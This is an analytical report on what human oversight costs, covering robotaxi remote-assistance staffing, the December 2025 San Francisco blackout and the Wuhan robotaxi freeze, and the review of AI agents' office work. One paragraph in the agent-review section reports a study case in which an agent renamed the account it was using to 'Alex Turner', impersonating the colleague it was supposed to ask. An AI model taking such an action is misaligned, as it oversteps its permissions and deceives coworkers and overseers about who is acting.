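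An Aurora spokeswoman told Transport Topics that on longer routes a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back seat to help with problems, not to observe the driving. If the specialist earns as much as a driver and the carrier pays, the 18-cent saving disappears once specialists ride on more than about 17 percent of the miles. A buyer comparing "driverless" services therefore needs to know what share of miles the truck drives with nobody in it.

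## Staffing remote assistance for robotaxis

An observer in a truck serves one vehicle for the whole trip. A robotaxi company can instead employ remote assistants in an office, where each one helps many cars an hour. The labor cost per mile then depends on how often the cars need help, how long each request takes, and how many extra assistants the company keeps for busy periods.

### What an assistant does

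Most requests for remote assistance are short. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an agent certified for that type of task, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests on their own before an agent answers, so counting requests would overstate the agents' workload.

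Companies differ in how much they let assistants do. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car stops and proposes a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

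Remote assistants' work changes as the cars improve. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* reports that cars run by Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, once needed remote guidance to get past a street sweeper or a parked vehicle but now do so on their own. One operator who joined in 2024 spends much of her day reminding riders to fasten seat belts and close doors. Better driving software will not eliminate these reminders, because the need for them grows with the number of riders.

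### How many cars one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without human attention. Dividing this by the time each intervention takes, and adding one, gives the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

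Suppose a car drives for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of help from a remote assistant. While it drives, the assistant can help 24 other cars for a minute each, so the fan-out, the number of cars one assistant can serve, is 25. Halving the length of each intervention raises the fan-out to 49, and so does doubling the time between interventions. A better screen for the assistant can therefore raise the fan-out as much as better driving software.

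The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that cars never need help at the same time. It also assumes that operators waste no attention. People who control several robots often return to one before it needs them, so they manage fewer than the formula predicts. Robotaxis mostly avoid this problem because the car initiates each request.

Choosing the wrong neglect time causes much larger errors. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) assumes that a car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, which would mean a fan-out of 4,765. Waymo's actual staffing, worked out below, is about one agent for every 17 moving cars. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 test record in California and is the time between disengagements, when the self-driving system stopped driving. A car can send many routine requests for advice without disengaging, so disengagement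 rates are of little use for planning a remote assistance team.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* also reverses the relationship, using a measured fan-out to calculate how much effort each robot demands. An outsider can do a similar calculation for Waymo. If one agent covers 17 moving cars, each car can receive at most 3.5 minutes of help per hour of driving.

### What Waymo's assistants cost

In February 2026, Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles a week with 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars. The table assumes that moving cars average 20 mph and that an agent costs $30 an hour.

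| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cars per agent on duty | 3,000 / 70 | 43 |
| Cars moving at an average moment | 4 million miles / 168 hours / 20 mph | 1,190 |
| Moving cars per agent on duty | 1,190 / 70 | 17 |
| Paid agent hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Cost per mile | 11,760 × $30 / 4 million | 9 cents |
| Cost per ride | 11,760 × $30 / 400,000 | 88 cents |

The assistance ratio of 43 includes cars that are parked, charging or in for repair, which seldom need advice. The ratio of 17 is closer to an assistant's workload, but it depends on the assumed speed. It would be 23 at 15 mph and 14 at 25 mph. The cost of remote assistance per mile does not depend on speed. A driver paid $30 an hour and averaging 20 mph would cost $1.50 per mile, about 17 times as much as remote assistance.

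About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where wages are lower. If agents there cost $10 an hour and American agents cost $30, remote assistance costs about 6 cents per mile, or 59 cents per ride. Moving all the work to the United States would then add around $6 million a year, or 29 cents per ride.

Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock also requires a much larger staff. May Mobility told Markey that its assistants work 6 hours and 55 minutes of each 7-hour-45-minute shift, because they take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Five such shifts a week add up to less than 35 hours of work. On that schedule, filling the 70 positions would take about 340 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo would then have about nine cars in its fleet for each agent employed.

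The $30 has to cover those breaks and the cost of training. Motional trains new agents for about 60 days. Pony.ai trains new hires for a month, and then an experienced operator supervises each one individually for about six months. A company that doubles its fleet every year will therefore always be paying many people who are not yet fully productive, unless the help each car needs falls as quickly as the fleet grows.

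### The rest of the workforce

Remote assistance is a small part of the labor needed to run a robotaxi service. Waymo's 70 agents include the event response team that handles collisions, but not the rider support staff who call passengers when a trip is interrupted, the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, or the crews who fetch a car that cannot continue.

Some of these jobs are very small. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo pays DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers have left open, because the cars can't close them. If each visit costs $10 and one ride in 50 needs one, that adds 20 cents to the average ride, almost a quarter of what remote assistance costs.

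Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, built cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service. They drew on observations, company documents and 27 interviews with experts, according to Salvador (2026) in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. The models predict that a robotaxi service would have 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline jobs than a traditional taxi service, and that the remaining jobs would pay more.

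That leaves 24 to 43 jobs out of every 100. Remote assistance at Waymo's ratio would account for about six of them. If the other workers cost as much per hour as a driver, frontline labor would cost 36 to 65 cents per mile, or four to seven times as much as remote assistance alone. This estimate is rough because it combines one company's ratio with a model of a different service, but it suggests that a buyer should spend at least as much effort on the depot's staffing plan as on the assistance ratio.

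Kaplan and colleagues also found that utilization and annual mileage affected competitiveness most. A car that carries few passengers has to recover the cost of its sensors, cleaning and share of the night shift from few fares. Salvador cites the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed.

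### The rates that companies withhold

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote assistants intervene. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the rate a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

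Waymo pays for 106 seconds of agent time per ride, which limits how many requests agents can handle. If agents are busy half the time and each request takes 30 seconds, they handle an average of nearly two requests per ride, or one every 6 miles. If each request takes two minutes, they handle one every 23 miles. Both rates are consistent with 70 agents, so a regulator cannot determine how independent the cars are from the assistance ratio alone.

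Only Waymo uses assistants outside the United States, and the senator's office considers this risky, partly because messages take longer to arrive. The median delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the country. The extra delay would matter for remote driving, which the report says can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. But it makes little difference to advice that takes several seconds to prepare, especially if the car is stopped.

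Assistants' mistakes are a better reason for concern. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad advice but did not do so. Losses from such mistakes belong in E, the residual error cost, and may increase if a company hurries its assistants to improve its ratio. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for assistants' location and qualifications and require companies to report on their remote operations.

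Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, faced an outcry in 2023 over how much its cars relied on remote staff. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that this should not have been a scandal, since other companies also rely on remote staff for good reason. He considers these workers drivers in a practical sense, whatever their employers call them. He writes that what matters for the business is how often a car meets something it can't handle.

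### Ratios in China

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. In March 2026, WeRide (2026), a Chinese company that operates robotaxis in several countries, told investors that each remote assistant now handled 40 vehicles, up from 10 in 2024, "making labor cost marginal." Its total cost of ownership had also fallen by about 38 percent, partly because the vehicles had become cheaper to build.

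This estimate of what such a change is worth assumes that an assistant costs 40 yuan an hour and that the company staffs the service around the clock. The last column compares the cost with 394 yuan. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* gives this figure as the average daily net revenue per car that Pony.ai reported for its newest cars on its best day in Shenzhen.

| Vehicles per assistant | Assistant hours per vehicle per day | Cost per vehicle per day | Share of 394 yuan |
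|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 320 yuan | 81% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 96 yuan | 24% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 yuan | 6% |
| 80 | 0.3 | 12 yuan | 3% |

Hardly any robotaxi could make money at Chinese fares with only three vehicles per assistant. Going from 3 to 10 vehicles per assistant saves 224 yuan in wages per vehicle per day, and going from 10 to 40 saves another 72. Going from 40 to 80 saves only 12 more. A company that has reached 40 therefore has little left to save on wages, and a single hour with too few assistants could easily cost it more than it would save.

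WeRide does not say whether its ratio counts the whole fleet or only vehicles in service. The ratio may also differ between cities. In November 2025, WeRide set a medium-term target of only 10 vehicles per assistant in Abu Dhabi. It expected that ratio, combined with longer hours and more than 25 trips per vehicle per day, to make the service there profitable.

Goldman Sachs, quoted by KrASIA, estimates that there are six vehicles per remote worker today and that there will be 26 by 2035. Today's figure is well below Waymo's 43, possibly because Goldman counts everyone on the payroll rather than only those on duty. If so, its figure is not far from the nine cars per employee estimated above for Waymo. Ratios are comparable only if they all count people employed or all count people on duty.

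Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, told Longport that companies running driverless fleets should shift their focus from miles per intervention to the remote assistance ratio, the number of cars per remote assistant. The ratio is more useful for estimating costs, but a company can improve it immediately by putting fewer assistants on duty. Cars would then wait longer for help, so a buyer should also ask for the waiting time in the busiest hour.

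Gasgoo reports that Pony.ai now earns a profit on each vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that WeRide breaks even on its vehicles in Abu Dhabi. Both companies still lost money overall in 2025, and Pony.ai's net loss was $76.8 million. Caixin's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) puts Pony.ai's break-even point at 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis; the company had 1,446 in late March.

### Why small teams need more spare people

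If 50 requests arrive per minute on average and each takes one minute, they keep 50 people busy. But with a team of exactly 50, the queue would keep growing, because 60 requests arrive in some minutes and the idle time in quieter minutes can't be recovered.

The usual rule for setting the margin is square-root staffing:

agents = R + β√R

In the staffing formula R + β√R, R is the average workload, or requests per minute multiplied by minutes per request. β sets the quality of service and is often close to 1. The formula includes a square root because when requests arrive independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the average. With β at 1, a workload of 50 requires about 57 agents, and a workload of 5 requires seven or eight.

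| Requests per minute | Agents needed | Share of time busy | Wages per request at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 or 8 | 63–71% | 70–80 cents |
| 50 | 57 | 88% | 57 cents |
| 500 | 522 | 96% | 52 cents |

With 57 agents, roughly one request in five has to wait, and the average wait for those requests is about nine seconds. With seven agents for five requests per minute, about one in three has to wait, for an average of half a minute. The smaller team therefore costs more per request and gives worse service.

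Ten cities with their own teams of seven or eight would employ 70 to 80 people to do the work of a single team of 57. A shared pool like Waymo's achieves this saving only if its members can replace one another. If a tenth of requests need a special certificate, the company in effect runs a team of seven or eight inside the larger one. The inefficiency of small teams may partly explain a low target such as WeRide's in Abu Dhabi, since a new operation in one city has few vehicles to share the spare staff.

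Once the pool is large, further growth brings little benefit. Going from 5 to 50 requests per minute saves at least 13 cents per request, and going from 50 to 500 saves 5 cents. At that point, the assistance ratio can rise much further only if cars need help less often or assistants work faster.

The rule assumes that requests are independent. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies requests that arrive in batches. In its example, a car that predicts trouble sends several simulated scenarios of the road ahead to different assistants, so that an answer is ready for whichever one occurs. A road closure that stops several cars at once can also produce a batch of requests.

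If the same 50 requests per minute arrive in groups of four and each takes exactly one minute, the typical swing in the number of open requests doubles from 7 to 14, so the company needs 64 agents instead of 57. Daw and colleagues still find remote assistance far more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

### When demand triples

Square-root staffing covers ordinary variation in demand, but not a citywide emergency at any reasonable value of β. For example, a team of 70 agents who each handle one request per minute can comfortably meet a normal demand of 50 requests per minute. If demand triples to 150 for an hour, the backlog grows by 80 requests per minute and reaches 4,800. When demand returns to normal, only 20 agents are free to work on the backlog, so clearing it takes four hours.

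That is an upper bound, and for robotaxis it is far too high. Waymo has only 3,000 cars, and a car waiting for an answer does not send new requests. Suppose 1,200 cars are on the road and each normally needs help once every 24 minutes of driving. If each starts needing help every 8 minutes, the queue grows until about 640 cars have stopped. The other 560 then send 70 requests per minute, which the team can handle. When conditions return to normal, the backlog clears in about 20 minutes.

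The more realistic estimate is better for the remote assistance office but worse for street traffic. At any moment during the surge, more than half the cars are stopped, for about nine minutes each time. Over 300 cars would have stopped within the first five minutes, leaving a manager very little time to notice the problem and act.

Even this estimate assumes that a car can leave as soon as an assistant answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith observed from pictures of San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may then spend time on a car that can't move until somebody frees the one in front. Smith says systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate across the industry, and that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone.

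Where a car waits for help also matters, because a car at the roadside can wait its turn without blocking anyone. During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over. An operator spent several tense hours checking on them and calling passengers, KrASIA reports. In San Francisco three months later, some cars waited at intersections, where they could block traffic.

### The San Francisco blackout

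On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

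According to Waymo's (2026) timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, the company's cars met the first dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had also lost power. Around 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, adding to already severe traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

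Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully that day.

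Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars that stopped. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Its other figures are consistent with Waymo's filing. It counts at least 63 manual retrievals, or 4 percent of the stops.

A few of the stops caused serious problems, although the result was not terrible judged by the fallback rate alone. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

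The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. The same surge had overwhelmed both the remote assistants and the hotline, so the people who could have reported which cars were blocking a fire engine also had to wait.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. It is unclear how many cars they moved. Carroll described moving them as a regular task, while Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved during the outage. Smith points out that first responders in San Francisco and Austin in effect subsidize robotaxi companies. Their time is part of F, the cost of a rescue, even though the companies don't pay for it.

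At a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, and spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number of stalled cars three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

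Tesla's ride service in the Bay Area kept running through the blackout because, according to Electrek, every car had a human driver. Cars in such a service never have to wait for remote help, but the operator pays for a driver on every mile, even when there is no blackout.

### Preventing the surge or staffing for it

Waymo focused on reducing requests. It told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars more context and reduces their need for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo product director saying that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." Waymo also told the city that it had given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training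 and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

The cost of the alternative explains this choice. Handling 150 requests per minute without long waits would take about 162 agents, 92 more than Waymo has on duty. At $30 an hour around the clock, the additional 92 would cost $24 million a year, or $1.16 per ride. Remote assistance would then cost more than twice as much as it does now, and the additional agents would be idle on almost every day of the year.

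Suspending the service early is also much cheaper than keeping a permanent reserve. Waymo provides about 2,400 rides in an average hour. At an assumed $20 per ride, stopping the whole fleet for an hour loses $48,000 in fares. The company could do this about 500 times a year before the lost fares exceeded the cost of the reserve. Even allowing for angry passengers and lost customers, a manager who sees the queue growing should stop accepting new rides within minutes.

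Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available, call in more assistants or transfer work to another center. Making fewer cars available works only if the cars already on the road can finish their trips or park safely, because stopping new rides doesn't help a car that is already waiting in an intersection.

Waymo's fix also covers only one cause. Cars that can cross dark intersections without remote help may still all need it at once in a flood, earthquake or large evacuation. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States under normal conditions. If all those vehicles needed remote drivers at once, the operators would face 147,000 requests. A company planning for such events needs a rule for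 what each car does when no operator responds, and a way to reach city officials without relying on the same overloaded staff.

### Wuhan and the limits of remote help

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go service, which had over 1,000 cars in the city. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police said that nobody was hurt and that initial findings pointed to a "system malfunction." Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino.

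In San Francisco the cars could still drive, and most left as soon as they had an answer or the way was clear, so more assistants would have shortened the queue. The police statement about Wuhan suggests a system fault, in which case extra assistants might have been unable to move the cars. Cars that share software or servers can all fail at once for the same reason, so the square-root rule can't reliably predict how many people a company needs.

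The company then needs people who can reach the cars. If a crew needs 20 minutes to travel to a car, free the passengers and move it, clearing 100 cars within two hours takes 17 crews, or more in heavy traffic. A company that rarely needs more than two or three crews will not keep 17 on standby, so it has to arrange help in advance from towing firms or other drivers, or else rely on the police.

The failure of Baidu's cars also affected its competitors. Chinese ministries ordered companies on April 14 to correct problems, Caixin reports. Beijing then suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities, according to Gioino. Pony.ai had planned to more than double its fleet by the end of the year. A suspension delays the growth that is supposed to spread its fixed costs over more cars.

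## Costing human review in AI agent workflows

Checking an AI agent's market report takes much longer than answering a robotaxi's question. The robotaxi's remote assistant usually needs to look at one stretch of street, while the report's reviewer has to read it, look up its figures and decide whether a client should see it. The total cost also depends on when a person steps in.

### Approvals, final reviews and escalations

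An agent can pause before each action, such as sending an email or changing a record, and wait for a person to approve it. Approvals raise M because tasks that go well need them too. If a task needs ten approvals and each takes a minute of a $60-an-hour employee's time, approvals cost $10 per task.

Reviewing the finished result also raises M, because the reviewer has to read the good results as well as the bad ones. Each rejected result counts toward p, and redoing it costs F.

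With escalation, the agent finishes most cases alone, and a person handles only those that the agent or a routing rule marks as doubtful. Escalated cases raise p, while M falls to zero unless someone also checks a sample of the other cases. A stricter rule sends more cases to people, which raises p and should lower E.

All of these arrangements were in use by 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 agent systems in live or pilot use. Of the 60 that reported how long the agent worked alone, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent for fewer than five. Of the 31 that reported how they evaluated results, 74 percent relied on people. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and the answers predate current models, so the data are better evidence of how firms arrange checks than of how common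 each arrangement is now.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. At one team, the agent suggests repairs to live computer systems and engineers carry them out. Other teams have a second AI model score each answer, then have experts review all the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Checking the sample adds a little to M, but without it the firm could not estimate E for the high-scoring answers.

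A final review can come too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed agent runs. The typical error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run and became visible only after a further 67 percent of it. Because machine time is cheap, stopping a failing run early saves little. The delay matters more when the agent changes something outside its own workspace.

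One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner," sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended 22 minutes later. Someone reviewing only the result would have seen that the work was not done, but might not have noticed the renamed account. An employee asked to approve the renaming could have stopped it in seconds. But the study that describes this run covers only failed runs, so it can't show how many approvals a firm would pay for on runs that were going well.

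### The GDPval method

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. It comes with a simple method for costing final review, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, call "try 1 time, then fix it." A model does the task, an expert checks the result, and the expert does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected cost is

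cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost

where w is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred its work to a human professional's. This is A + M + pF with p = 1 − w and F = H.

Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes for each of the 220 tasks in the analysis, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each model made the work. A figure below 1 means the model made it slower or more expensive.

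| Model | Win rate | Cheaper, ignoring review and failures | Faster, with review and redoing | Cheaper, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task to run, plus $86 for expert review and an average of $220 for redoing failed work. The total of $307 was 15 percent less than having experts do every task. GPT-4o was cheaper to run but lost money, because experts spent $86 per task on review and still had to redo seven tasks in eight. At these review costs, a model's work has to pass review at least 24 percent of the time to save money and 28 percent to save time.

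The expert could also ask the model to try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, retrying until GPT-5 succeeds makes the work 1.63 times cheaper, and allowing only a second attempt lowers the cost from $307 to $274. This assumption overstates the savings if some tasks are harder for the model than others. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 78 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, which also averages 39 percent. A second attempt then raises the cost from $307 to $329, because the expert reviews two failed drafts of every hard task. Patwardhan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, since an expert who has seen the first failure can give better instructions for the second attempt.

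### What counts as good enough

The win rate is a strict standard because it counts work slightly worse than a professional's as a failure. When other experts reviewed tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only those, p would fall from 61 to about 18 percent and the cost per task to about $151. A firm can therefore save more by deciding what quality is acceptable than by switching to a better model.

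About 3 percent of the losses, or 1.8 percent of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If reviewers miss a quarter of these, an average cost of about $12,000 per missed error would cancel the whole $54 that GPT-5 saves per task. The GDPval calculation leaves out both this cost and the cost of checking human work, which many firms already pay and should add to H.

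Writing the instructions takes time too. GDPval's tasks come with a full description of what the client wants, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length. A manager who spends 20 minutes explaining each task to an agent should count that time in M, unless an employee would have needed the same explanation. Zou and colleagues recommend measuring the time people spend on feedback at every phase, including both setting up the task and checking the result.

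### Newer scores

Models have improved a great deal since that analysis. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives it a GDPval score of 84.9 percent, compared with 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. These scores all count ties as well as wins, so they are not comparable with the 39 percent for GPT-5 in the table.

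If a firm accepts ties and other costs are unchanged, a model score of 84.9 percent reduces the cost of a $361 task to about $142, including $86 for review. A model that never failed would still leave a cost of about $87, so at 84.9 percent a firm has more to gain from cheaper review than from fewer failures.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks newer models on the same tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 points. The points measure how models perform relative to one another, so a buyer can use them to choose a model but not to estimate p, which depends on how often an expert would accept the work.

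### A $400 report

Suppose an analyst who costs $40 an hour takes ten hours to write a report, so H is $400. An agent can draft it for $2. A senior colleague who costs $120 an hour checks the draft in half an hour, which makes M $60. When the colleague rejects a draft, the analyst writes the report from scratch, so F is also $400. If the colleague rejects 59 percent of drafts, and errors that slip through cost the same either way, the average report costs

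2 + 60 + 0.59 × 400 = $298

This saves $102, or about a quarter. The break-even fallback rate is (400 − 2 − 60) / 400, or 84.5 percent.

The example's 59 percent failure rate is close to a recent result on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a success rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which means it failed 58.7 percent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. At that agent's failure rate, the report in the example would have cost $452, so the same workflow would have gone from losing $52 per report to saving $102 in about a year.

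A firm's own rejection rate will differ, because its reports may be easier than freelance projects or its clients harder to please. A trial on 100 of its reports is enough for a first decision. If reviewers reject 59 of them, the true rate probably lies between 49 and 69 percent, well below the break-even rate.

The length of the review needs as much attention as the failure rate. The table shows the cost per report for different review times.

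| Senior colleague's time | Reject 59% | Reject 30% | Reject 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes ($60) | $298 | $182 | $122 |
| 1 hour ($120) | $358 | $242 | $182 |
| 2 hours ($240) | $478 | $362 | $302 |

A two-hour review by a senior colleague takes a fifth of the time the analyst would have spent writing the draft, but the colleague earns three times as much per hour. Using the agent therefore loses money unless the colleague accepts at least 60 percent of its drafts. Comparing only the hours spent on review and writing would understate the cost of review.

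F is just as uncertain. An analyst who can reuse half of a rejected draft might finish the report for $200, which lowers the average cost in the original example to $180. If the analyst first has to work out which of the draft's figures are real, F might be $500 and the average cost $357.

### Escalating only the doubtful cases

A firm doesn't have to review everything an agent does if the agent's stated confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The workflow accepts verdicts above a chosen confidence level and sends the others to a clinician.

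If nobody looks at the accepted verdicts, the cost per case is A + pF, where p is the share that goes to the clinician. The share of cases that end with the right answer is

reliability = (1 − p) × a + p × h

Here, a is the share of accepted verdicts that are right, and h is the share of escalated cases that the clinician gets right. No clinicians took part in the experiment, so the researchers assumed that h was 90 percent.

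Half of the cases were used to choose a confidence level for each system, and the other half to test it. To qualify, a system had to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 76 percent of cases would end correctly.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify, GPT-5.4 required clinicians to review 39.2 percent of cases, compared with 29.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude's confidence was a better predictor of its mistakes. Based on the published figures, about 84 percent of Claude's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. If a clinician's review costs $50, Claude's lower review rate saves $48,000 per 10,000 cases.

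Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave only five confidence levels, met the target only when clinicians reviewed every case. GLM-5.2 was among the three most accurate systems and sent 10.9 percent of cases to clinicians, but its result was too close to the target to qualify.

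How much more review one system needs than another depends partly on luck. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax M3, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more reliable. This was because the nearest confidence level available for Qwen happened to be much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems at several targets.

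A 76 percent target is also low for most purposes, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. With an 85 percent target, every system had to send more than 90 percent of cases to clinicians. This is partly because of the assumption that clinicians are right 90 percent of the time, which means overall accuracy can't exceed 90 percent unless the agent's accepted verdicts are more accurate than that. A firm using this method has to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as the agent's.

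### When code review becomes the bottleneck

Programming has the best field evidence on review load because developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

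The company reached its goal in April 2026. By then AI was involved in about 90 percent of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The next table applies the reported shares to a starting volume of 100.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
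| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Reviews with written comments grew by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented about as much as before. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

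The company therefore reduced M per change mainly by having people read less of the code. It is unclear whether E rose. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a quick repair. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. Most of the extra time may be waiting, so this evidence doesn't justify raising M by 20 percent. The delay still matters if customers are waiting for the change.

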